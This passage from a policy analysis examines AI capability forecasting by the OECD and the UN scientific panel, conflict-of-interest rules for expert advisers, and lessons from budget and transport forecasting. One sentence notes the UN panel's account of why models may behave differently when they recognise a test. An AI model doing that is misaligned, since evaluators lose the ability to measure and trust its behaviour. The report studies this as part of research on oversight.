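| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Fifty years of steady growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, but mostly lags at physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

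Bengio and colleagues judged all four OECD scenarios plausible in February, but nobody attached probabilities to them. The stall scenario is useful because the British government's set has no equivalent. However, it assumed that progress would hit fundamental limits after 2025, which is no longer credible because in 2026 AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and broke into a well-built test network. Progress could still stall at a higher level in 2027, so the OECD should update the scenario instead of dropping it.

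A minister may also wrongly take "Progress continues" to mean that the current trend continues. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 5.7 doublings from 3.1 hours. At METR's two doubling rates, AI would complete METR's kind of software task at that length, with 80 per cent success, between May 2028 and June 2029. The scenario covers a much wider range of work, so 2030 could still be about right for the rest.

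The OECD could make its scenarios easier to check by following the IPCC and giving a range of outcomes for each one. For example, it could say that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the time horizon at the end of 2028 will very likely fall between two stated figures. It would not need to say how likely each scenario is.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a second panel in 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2, with the United States against, to appoint the panel's 40 members for three-year terms. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. He co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

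The panel must publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which should be relevant to policy without recommending specific policies. It can also issue shorter briefs. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's remit, so the panel cannot give defence ministries much of what they need.

Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments. Four of the 40 have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. That is a far smaller share than on Trump's science council, but the EU's AI Act panel allows no such ties. The UN panel's founding resolution did not settle how the panel would make its rules, including those on conflicts of interest. No AI developer is among the panel's listed donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network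 Fund, a philanthropic body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 virtual meetings. The panel worked far faster than the IPCC typically does, and it postponed wider consultation with outside experts. The report reflects a "broad consensus", and members do not have to agree with every point.

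The panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The panel concludes that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", a stronger statement than one would expect from scientists who tend to avoid dramatic claims.

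The panel is much vaguer about the future. It divides possible developments into short, medium and long term without defining any of them. The short term includes "early agentic systems handling real-world tasks", which companies were already selling when the report appeared. The long term includes "self-improving agents", but in November the head of Google DeepMind said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Nobody can say whether this counts against the panel's forecast, because the panel gave no dates and did not say how much human help a self-improving agent may have.

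The panel comes closest to a dated capability forecast when it reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it says, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". The panel could have used its own figures to give a date range instead of "soon". Growth from METR's 3.1 hours to a 40-hour week takes 3.7 doublings, so AI would reach that length between July 2027 and July 2028. The panel could also have stated the 80 per cent success rate and how confident its members were that the trend would hold.

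The panel cited a survey that included economists and AI researchers. The median economist expected American productivity, after allowing for changes in labour and capital, to be growing by about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or by between 1.9 and 2.0 per cent in a scenario with rapid AI progress. Most of the disagreement about growth was among people considering the same scenario, so agreeing on how fast AI will improve would settle only a small part of it.

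### Independence, legitimacy and the two-track proposal

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He reports that the bloc wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

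Both sides had a reasonable case. Governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in, especially if it contains bad news about an industry they want to build, but if they have a say over the text, they can weaken the bad news. Forecasts are particularly vulnerable to this because there is no measurement yet to contradict a delegate who asks for a softer figure.

Pouget and colleagues had proposed a way around the problem in August 2024. They wanted the UN to run a slow, broad assessment in which governments took part much as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year through a separate body. They suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council host this body. The two bodies could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but neither would control the other.

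They argued that no single process could do both jobs. Countries that care mostly about gaining access to AI would not support a report devoted to its dangers, while a report that covered everything would take longer and give governments more to argue about. They also warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

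The UN went ahead with something close to what they had warned against. Its panel covers languages, farming, children's rights and many other subjects, and experts control the text. This breadth has left less room for forecasting. The preliminary report covers future capabilities mostly in one short list, while the Safety Report devotes twelve pages to them. But the General Assembly vote gives the UN panel a standing that the British-backed report lacks, and governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva a few days after publication. It is too early to say whether that will lead them to act.

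There are therefore two expert-led assessment processes, but governments have not approved the findings of any AI report. The processes also overlap. Besides Bengio, at least two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. Officials should not treat a conclusion that appears in both as the result of two independent assessments.

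An IPCC-style approval process would fill the political gap but would be a poor way to produce a capability forecast. The fastest IPCC reports take five years, during which AI time horizons would double nearly 14 times at METR's faster rate. Governments could more usefully approve a short statement of what AI can already do and leave forecasts with specific dates to the experts.

### Whether an annual report can keep up

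In October 2025, the Safety Report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", and announced the first of two interim updates. The second update, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

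The updates did not keep the next edition current. In February 2026, its latest figure for the 50 per cent time horizon was 2.5 hours. That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error whose low end was more than twice the edition's figure.

The UN panel's report began to go out of date just as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, eight days after the report appeared, and by 21 July *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) had also covered new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. The next annual report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as the panel's first comprehensive one, will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page). By then, time horizons will be about three to five times as long as in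 July 2026 if METR's doubling rates hold.

Some parts of these reports age more slowly. The UN panel's explanation of why models may behave differently when they recognise a test will be useful for longer than any benchmark score. A stated trend also stays useful for longer than a single measurement, because readers can extend it to the present and see whether new models are above or below it.

More frequent updates would keep the measurements closer to current. At the faster doubling rate, a year-old figure understates the current time horizon by a factor of almost seven, and a three-month-old figure by a factor of 1.6. The UN panel could publish quarterly figures as thematic briefs, which need less review than the annual report. The topics it has listed so far include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not the growth of AI's capabilities.

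## Conflict-of-interest rules and the evidence on whether they work

The UN panel's founding resolution left many of its conflict-of-interest rules unsettled, but older advisory bodies have had decades to write such rules. Researchers have studied how well some of these rules work, mostly on committees that assess drugs and in laboratory games where people guess the value of coins in a jar. There seem to be no similar studies of AI forecasters, so governments have to use these results and judge where they don't apply to AI forecasting.

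### From disclosure to exclusion

Suppose a government wants to put a professor on a panel that will estimate when AI can do most office work, and she owns $200,000 of shares in an AI developer. The mildest remedy is disclosure, where she reports the shares and readers decide how much they matter. Balance goes a little further by adding members with opposing interests or views. Under recusal, she leaves the room and gives up her vote whenever a question affects the company. Divestment means she sells the shares, and exclusion means the government appoints somebody else.

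The ranking is rough. A member who sells her shares in a company may still have friends there or hope to work there. Recusal suits a committee that considers twenty drugs a year, because a member can miss the one in which she has a conflict. It is less suitable for a forecasting panel, where a member who had to leave whenever timelines came up could contribute little.

### Six sets of rules

| Rule | What it requires | When it gives way | Can the public see a member's interests? |
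|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208 | Staying out of matters that affect one's own or close family's finances | An official grants a waiver | Usually only if there is a waiver |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Membership "fairly balanced" in points of view | No fixed test of balance | The Act does not require it |
| National Academies | No member with a current conflict | The conflict is unavoidable and the Academies publish it | Only in that case |
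| IPCC policy of 2011 | Authors and officers declare current interests and resolve conflicts | The person's contribution is unique and the conflict manageable | Only in that case |
| AI Act scientific panel (Regulation 2025/454) | Independence from every AI provider | No exception in the Act | Yes |
| UN AI panel | Members declare financial, professional and personal conflicts | Not settled in the resolution | Not settled in the resolution |

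The American criminal conflict-of-interest law covers outside experts who serve part-time as "special government employees", as most advisory committee members do. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes two ways an agency can exempt them. Under section 208(b)(1), it can decide that an expert's interest is too small to affect her integrity. Under section 208(b)(3), which applies only to advisory committees, it can decide that its need for her outweighs the conflict, however large. A separate regulation lets agencies admit people whose relationships create only the appearance of a conflict.

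The law covers only some forecasting, because it applies to "particular matters", such as a contract or a rule for one industry, and not to broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people. A committee that recommends export rules for AI chips clearly has to obey it, but one that only estimates when AGI will arrive may not have to, even if officials then use the estimate to write those rules.

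The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to both kinds of committee, but its requirement that membership be "fairly balanced" is vague, and American courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce it. The Act did not stop Trump from drawing nearly all the first members of his science council from the technology industry.

The IPCC wrote its conflict-of-interest policy after the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed its procedures in 2010. Like the National Academies, the IPCC defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. Both bodies treat a strong opinion as a bias rather than a conflict, and sensibly handle it by including people with a balance of views. But a rule about current interests does not cover a scientist who hopes to join an AI developer next year.

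In practice these rules remove few people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited about 29 members to each of its 17 most recent opioid committee meetings up to May 2025, or nearly 500 invitations in total. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 15 recusals, one financial waiver and seven authorisations to take part despite an apparent conflict. Outsiders cannot tell whether 15 recusals was the right number, because the FDA has not finished the guidance that Congress required more than 13 years ago.

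### The waivers given to David Sacks

David Sacks was a special government employee while he advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. These employees face looser ethics rules because they are supposed to work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, as Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out in a letter questioning his position.

He received one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the cryptocurrency memo of 5 March 2025, which waived "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in that industry. This allowed him to work on rules for the whole industry, but the quoted words do not cover decisions about a single named company. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the memo was issued under section 208(b)(1), so the White House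 had to find that his remaining interest was small. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that the White House wrote in the waivers that he had sold or was selling most of his cryptocurrency and AI assets, and that the rest was "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The newspaper dates both waivers to March, but another account dates the AI waiver to June.

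Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks had sold holdings including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held more than 400 AI-linked technology investments. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the paperwork "sham ethics waivers" and told Allyn (2025) that they were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks answered on his podcast that he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" of holdings.

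Clark's comparison would fit even a careful waiver, because every waiver lifts the criminal ban in advance. Her complaint about the analysis behind these two waivers is more serious. Sacks may well have sold a great deal and still have had a substantial interest, since 400 stakes each worth 0.05 per cent of a fortune add up to 20 per cent of it. Most AI investments also gain value together if the government expects AI to advance quickly and regulates it lightly, whereas gains and losses across 400 unrelated industries would partly cancel out. Start-ups can also grow fiftyfold, so a stake that was trivial when the White House signed the waiver may not stay trivial.

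The statute leaves the waiver decision to the official responsible for the appointment, who presumably wants the person to start work. The Lever noted that Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the cryptocurrency waiver. A waiver would be more convincing if it stated the total value of the adviser's AI holdings and expired after six months. On the science council, Sacks could in principle qualify for a 208(b)(3) waiver, which would not require a finding that his interest is small.

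### Votes on American drug committees

The FDA's advisory committees provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because their members vote on questions worth a lot of money to a particular company. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

Members with a financial interest only in the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on the sponsor's advisory board and on no competitor's had 4.97 times the odds. If members with no ties were evenly split, those ratios would mean a 60 per cent and an 83 per cent chance of a favourable vote, respectively. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

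The evidence for Pham-Kanter's conclusion that exclusive ties bias votes and non-exclusive ones do not is weaker than it looks. Working back from the published p-values, and treating the groups as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 more than a third of the time. The study also cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because a specialist who already admires a company's drugs is more likely to accept a seat on its advisory board.

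Other studies found weaker links between conflicts and votes, or none. The campaign group Public Citizen examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes, but the group recommended recusal for large conflicts. Testimony from the consumer group CSPI (2024) describes a study of meetings from 2008 to 2014 that found no link between conflicts of appearance and votes, but had little statistical power. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported similar research. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

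These findings are compatible, because one biased vote seldom changes a committee's decision. Suppose each member of a committee of 13 has an even chance of voting yes. If one member's chance rises to 60 per cent, the chance of a yes majority rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. If 12 members' chances rise to 60 per cent, it rises to 75 per cent. Reassuring results from committees with a few conflicted members are therefore weak evidence about a council on which nearly everyone comes from the same industry.

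### Coin jars, house prices and disclosure

Disclosure is the least burdensome conflict-of-interest rule and the most common. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that it can make advice worse. In their main experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or listeners. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the advice and made a guess. The experimenters always paid listeners for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the listener's accuracy and others for a high guess, and told only some of the listeners about the conflict.

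| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

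Disclosure led advisers to inflate their advice to about $7 above their private estimates, up from about $3. Listeners discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the $4 increase. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but partly by accident, because the students tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up towards the truth. Individual guesses were still further off, and listeners earned less.

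Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel free to push harder once they have warned the listener, and they may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Listeners also have trouble ignoring a number even when they distrust it. In another experiment described in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Telling them that somebody had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference. An official who has heard a chief executive say "2027" may likewise have trouble ignoring that date.

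The coin experiment had only 21 advisers in the disclosed group, so it needed repeating. Sah replicated a later version that used house prices and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no effect on how recipients used the advice, but when she pooled her results with the original study's, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

Other experiments favour disclosure. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers had reputations and listeners learned the true values. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that disclosure worked in these experiments because it helped expose obvious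 lies. They argue that most conflicted professionals believe their own advice and that nobody can prove otherwise. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that disclosure could make bias worse even when advisers had reputations to protect.

Cain and Banker are defending Cain's own results, but their argument applies well to AI timelines. An executive who predicts AGI by 2030 can sincerely believe it, and nobody can contradict him with a measurement until 2030. Governments can create some of the feedback that helped in the other experiments by asking every adviser to forecast specific dated events in the next six to twelve months and publishing the scores. Twenty misses in the same direction would probably reveal a bias that a single miss would not.

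Disclosure may also help by motivating advisers to avoid conflicts so that they have nothing to declare, as experiments reported by Medical Xpress (2014) suggest. A government could encourage this by preferring applicants without conflicts when enough of them are qualified.

### What AI forecasters have at stake

Shares are the easiest interest to identify, but they are not always easy to sell. A researcher who has left a private AI company for a think tank may be unable to sell her shares readily, so a rule requiring her to divest would exclude her. The risk of losing shares can also deter people from criticising a former employer. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity under the company's exit paperwork if they refused to promise not to criticise it. Disclosure forms for former employees should therefore cover any agreement that limits what they can say, as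 well as their shares.

Academics more often depend on research grants or computing credits. AI developers mostly gain together when a government expects powerful AI soon, so a laboratory with credits from three developers could be more biased than one with credits from a single developer. Pham-Kanter's results might suggest the opposite, but they concern drug approvals, where rival companies want opposite votes because approving one company's drug can hurt the other's sales. Having several funders would help more if the question were whose model is best. Consultants deserve particular care, because their position resembles the advisory-board seats that had the largest effect in Pham-Kanter's study.

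Philanthropic money is harder to see. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money. At 11 per cent, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting, and naming the group would not have revealed its funders to the public.

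A forecaster at a nonprofit can truthfully name her employer without revealing that most of its funding comes from a foundation with firm views on AI risk. The foundation does not profit if advanced AI arrives soon, so a rule that covers only financial interests would miss it. A disclosure form could ask her to name any funder that provides more than a tenth of her employer's budget, whether or not that funder has a financial interest in the forecast.

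Almost every well-known forecaster also has a reputation that depends on past predictions. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter from a study of the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. Excluding forecasters for intellectual bias would be a mistake, because it would leave only candidates who had never published a scorable forecast. Panels could instead require each member to list previous forecasts, with dates and outcomes.

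The usual remedy for strong opinions on a panel is to include people with opposing views, but this may change how members give advice. In four experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second adviser was available. An optimist may feel free to exaggerate if she knows a pessimist will speak next. Organizers could reduce this temptation by collecting members' written probabilities before telling them who else is on the panel.

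### Witness or member

Strict rules can make forecasts less accurate when much of the expertise is inside companies. Suppose a company scientist's estimates of when a capability will arrive have a typical random error of one year, and are also two years too early because of her position. An outside academic has no such bias but a typical error of three years. The mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5 for the scientist and 3² = 9 for the academic, so a panel that listened only to the academic would do worse. If the panel added two years to the scientist's date, her mean squared error would fall to 1. If she expected the correction and doubled her bias to four years, as the advisers in the coin game roughly did, it would go back up to 5.

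The panel should therefore hear the scientist, but it does not have to let her vote. The FDA's opioid committees may each include one non-voting industry representative, who does not have to meet the conflict rules. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports a consultancy's survey of more than 400 past and present panel members. Two-thirds would let conflicted experts take part without a vote, 23 per cent would let them vote, and 10 per cent would exclude them. But in April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

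Taking away a conflicted expert's vote may not achieve much if the expert stays for the discussion. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the FDA says a committee member's main impact is the "contribution to the discussion". The World Health Organization's cancer research agency has a better model. It admits some conflicted scientists as "invited specialists", who share what they know but do not vote on whether a substance causes cancer or write the text that interprets the cancer data. A forecasting panel could go further by questioning company scientists in a recorded session, asking them to leave before it discusses probabilities, and sending any later questions in writing.

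Witnesses can still mislead a panel. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, members of the public with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. Researchers at Mass General Brigham analysed 1,481 public testimonies from 161 FDA meetings and found that most speakers supported approval, especially those with conflicts or personal experience of the drug. Many were probably sincere, since people helped by a drug have good reason to testify, but the committees still heard a lopsided sample. A forecasting panel should choose its own witnesses, including people who left a developer because they disagreed with it about AI progress.

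### The Ombudsman and Europe's AI standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write Europe's AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Industry experts help write the text, and government officials attend without a vote. Once the European Commission has approved a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the AI Act's corresponding requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 that big technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not see whom its members represented. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. Her letter to von der Leyen, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked among other things whether the standards bodies should have conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's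 own expert groups.

The European Commission replied that it had no official data on the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. According to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that industry must be central because it has the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards.

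That argument is reasonable, but the questionnaire is weak support for it. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with a technology company as a client, which is why the complainant had asked for consultants to declare their clients. Without a list of affiliations, neither the Commission nor its critics can prove their claims about industry's share. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues remained, including public access to minutes and to the list of participants.

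The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness but did not order the names to be published.

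The authors' interests matter less for a draft standard, because Commission officials can check it against the AI Act's requirements and reject it. They can't check a forecast for 2032 this way, so the Commission should not accept one from a group whose members' employers and clients it does not know.

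## Lessons from budget, transport and earlier AI assessments

Nobody can check a forecast for 2032 yet, but governments have been forecasting other things for decades, and researchers have compared many of those forecasts with what happened. Budget forecasts are among the best documented, because finance ministries forecast growth and borrowing every year and statisticians later publish the actual figures. Records also exist for transport and energy forecasts. Governments also commissioned reviews of AI in the 1960s and 1970s, long enough ago to see how they turned out.

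### Finance ministries and Chile's two panels

A finance minister has a motive to expect strong growth, because it gives her less reason to raise taxes or cut spending. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the outcomes. On average, the forecast budget balance was too favourable by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. The American and British three-year forecasts were too favourable by about 3 per cent of GDP. This was roughly the size of their actual deficits, so both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

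Frankel suggests that the bias grows with the forecast horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also worse in booms, when officials tended to assume that the growth would last.

Fiscal rules did not prevent over-optimistic forecasts. Countries in the euro area are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. For each percentage point that output was above trend, their three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by a further 0.54 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.29 in the whole sample. Frankel's follow-up, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, reports that most euro governments that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would soon be back under it. They could meet the rule on paper by changing the forecast, which was easier than changing the budget. An AI policy that takes effect when an official forecast passes some level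 would encourage governments to change the forecast in the same way. Tying the policy to a test result is safer.

Chile has outside experts, rather than the government, make the contested judgements in its budget rule. Since 2000 it has had a target for its structural balance, which is the budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, its main export. The government may run a larger deficit than the target only if output is below trend or copper is below its normal price. Two expert panels set trend output and the normal copper price each year, while elected politicians still decide what to tax and where to spend. Chile saved much of its revenue when copper prices soared between 2003 and 2008, and could afford to spend heavily in the 2009 recession.

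Frankel credits these institutions with Chile's lack of optimism. Its one-year forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points on growth and 1.4 per cent of GDP on the budget. But those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and most of the forecasts came before the new regime began in 2000. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa had no panels like Chile's, and their official budget forecasts were also too pessimistic on average. The case for the panels therefore rests more on how Chile behaved in one copper boom than on its average errors. The division of labour is still a good one for AI. A minister could decide how much to spend on preparation while outsiders judged a narrow input, such as how fast time horizons are doubling.

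### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain went further in 2010 and handed its official economic and budget forecasts to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does its main job, but requires it to do that job "objectively, transparently and impartially". The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of any of the three people who run it (Treasury Committee, *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026).

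The government still has some indirect influence. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, note that the OBR has to negotiate its budget out of the Treasury's own allocation, even though it judges the Treasury's plans. The Treasury also nominates the chair, and a veto over appointments does not help much if the government leaves the post empty. When Richard Hughes resigned in December 2025, after outsiders had gained early access to a Budget report, the Treasury took more than six months to propose a successor.

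The OBR has to assess its own accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of public borrowing in the 2024–25 financial year with the actual figure, £152 billion.

| Forecast made | Borrowing forecast | Spending too low by | Receipts too low by | Borrowing too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (central scenario) | £116bn | £216bn | £180bn | £36bn |
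| March 2023 | £85bn | £101bn | £35bn | £66bn |
| March 2024 | £87bn | £64bn | Almost nothing | £65bn |

The July 2020 scenario, the oldest forecast, came closest on borrowing, but only because two very large errors nearly cancelled out. An AI forecast can also come true for the wrong reasons, for example if computing power grows more slowly than expected while algorithms improve faster. Forecasters should therefore publish their forecasts for these components as well as the date.

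Some of these misses were not really the OBR's fault, because it has to assume that the government will do what it says. The government elected in July 2024 raised departmental spending that autumn. Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that, because of this assumption, underpredicting borrowing over five years was "a feature and not a bug". But Hughes, his successor, said that departments had consistently spent more than they planned, often for reasons people understood at the time, and welcomed the OBR's newer right to substitute its own figures. Chote worried that predicting what future governments would do could drag the OBR into politics. An AI forecaster would face the same choice over whether to assume that export controls or limits on training will stay as they are.

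### Independent and still wrong

Hughes told the committee that OBR forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's for the first three years ahead, but less accurate for years four and five. He pointed out that the Treasury had been forecasting during the calm economy of the 2000s, while the OBR had faced a pandemic and an energy crisis. That is a fair objection, but it also means the comparison can't show how much independence improved the forecasts for the first three years.

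The OBR's errors on productivity, or output per hour worked, are harder to excuse. Productivity growth averaged 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), the OBR justified its medium-term assumption as roughly halfway between the two. The IFS's *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025) describes the OBR's productivity forecasts as historically over-optimistic. In November 2025 the OBR finally cut its forecasts for productivity growth to 1 per cent or less in every year, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

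The forecasters had to decide which stretch of the past was normal, and they gave a good deal of weight to the wrong one. That explains the error without any need to suspect political pressure. People who extend METR's time-horizon trend face the same decision when they choose between the doubling time since 2019 and the shorter one since 2023. They could be independent of government and still not know which to pick.

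Independence also did not stop the government from trying to influence the forecast with selected evidence. Before each Budget, Treasury officials gave the OBR papers on how planned measures would help the economy. Chote could not remember a single paper in ten years in which officials admitted that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. When the OBR began to explain more openly how it counted such effects, ministries overwhelmed it with proposals. It eventually ignored any measure worth less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, which cut the number it considered from 19 to six. Developers would presumably also send an official AI forecaster evidence of their successes, so it would have to look for their failures itself.

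The blogger and former analyst Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that fiscal outcomes have become much worse since the OBR's creation. He writes that its five-year forecast moves up and down at random, and that governments respond by cutting and restoring investment because that is easier than dismissing staff. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejects fundamental reform, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blames chancellors for leaving themselves such thin margins. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, the remedy for AI policy is to avoid making an expensive decision depend on a small change in a forecast.

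The best argument for copying the OBR is that it publishes enough for its critics to make these complaints. The OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) explains that forecasters make only judgements they are willing to defend when they know they will have to justify them in detail. If the European Commission had been required to publish its working, somebody there would have had to think about the source of "already next year" before the speech.

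### Tram lines and optimism uplifts

Transport planners make larger errors than finance ministries. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) and found that nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 per cent for rail and 20 per cent for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should become smaller with experience, so the researchers suspected that planners were misleading people to get projects approved.

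Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner finds similar finished projects and works out the distribution of their cost overruns, not just the average. She then uses that distribution to adjust her own estimate. The method does not require her to predict what will go wrong with her project, or her superiors to decide whether she is lying.

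Consultants applied the method in 2004 to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. In the reference class, half of the rail projects had overrun by more than 40 per cent and a fifth by more than 57 per cent. The city therefore needed £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million (£255 million × 1.57) for an 80 per cent chance. Edinburgh opened most of that line in 2014, as part of a route between the city centre and the airport. The route cost £776 million, against a budget of £545 million that was meant to pay for a longer one, so knowing about the method does not guarantee a realistic budget.

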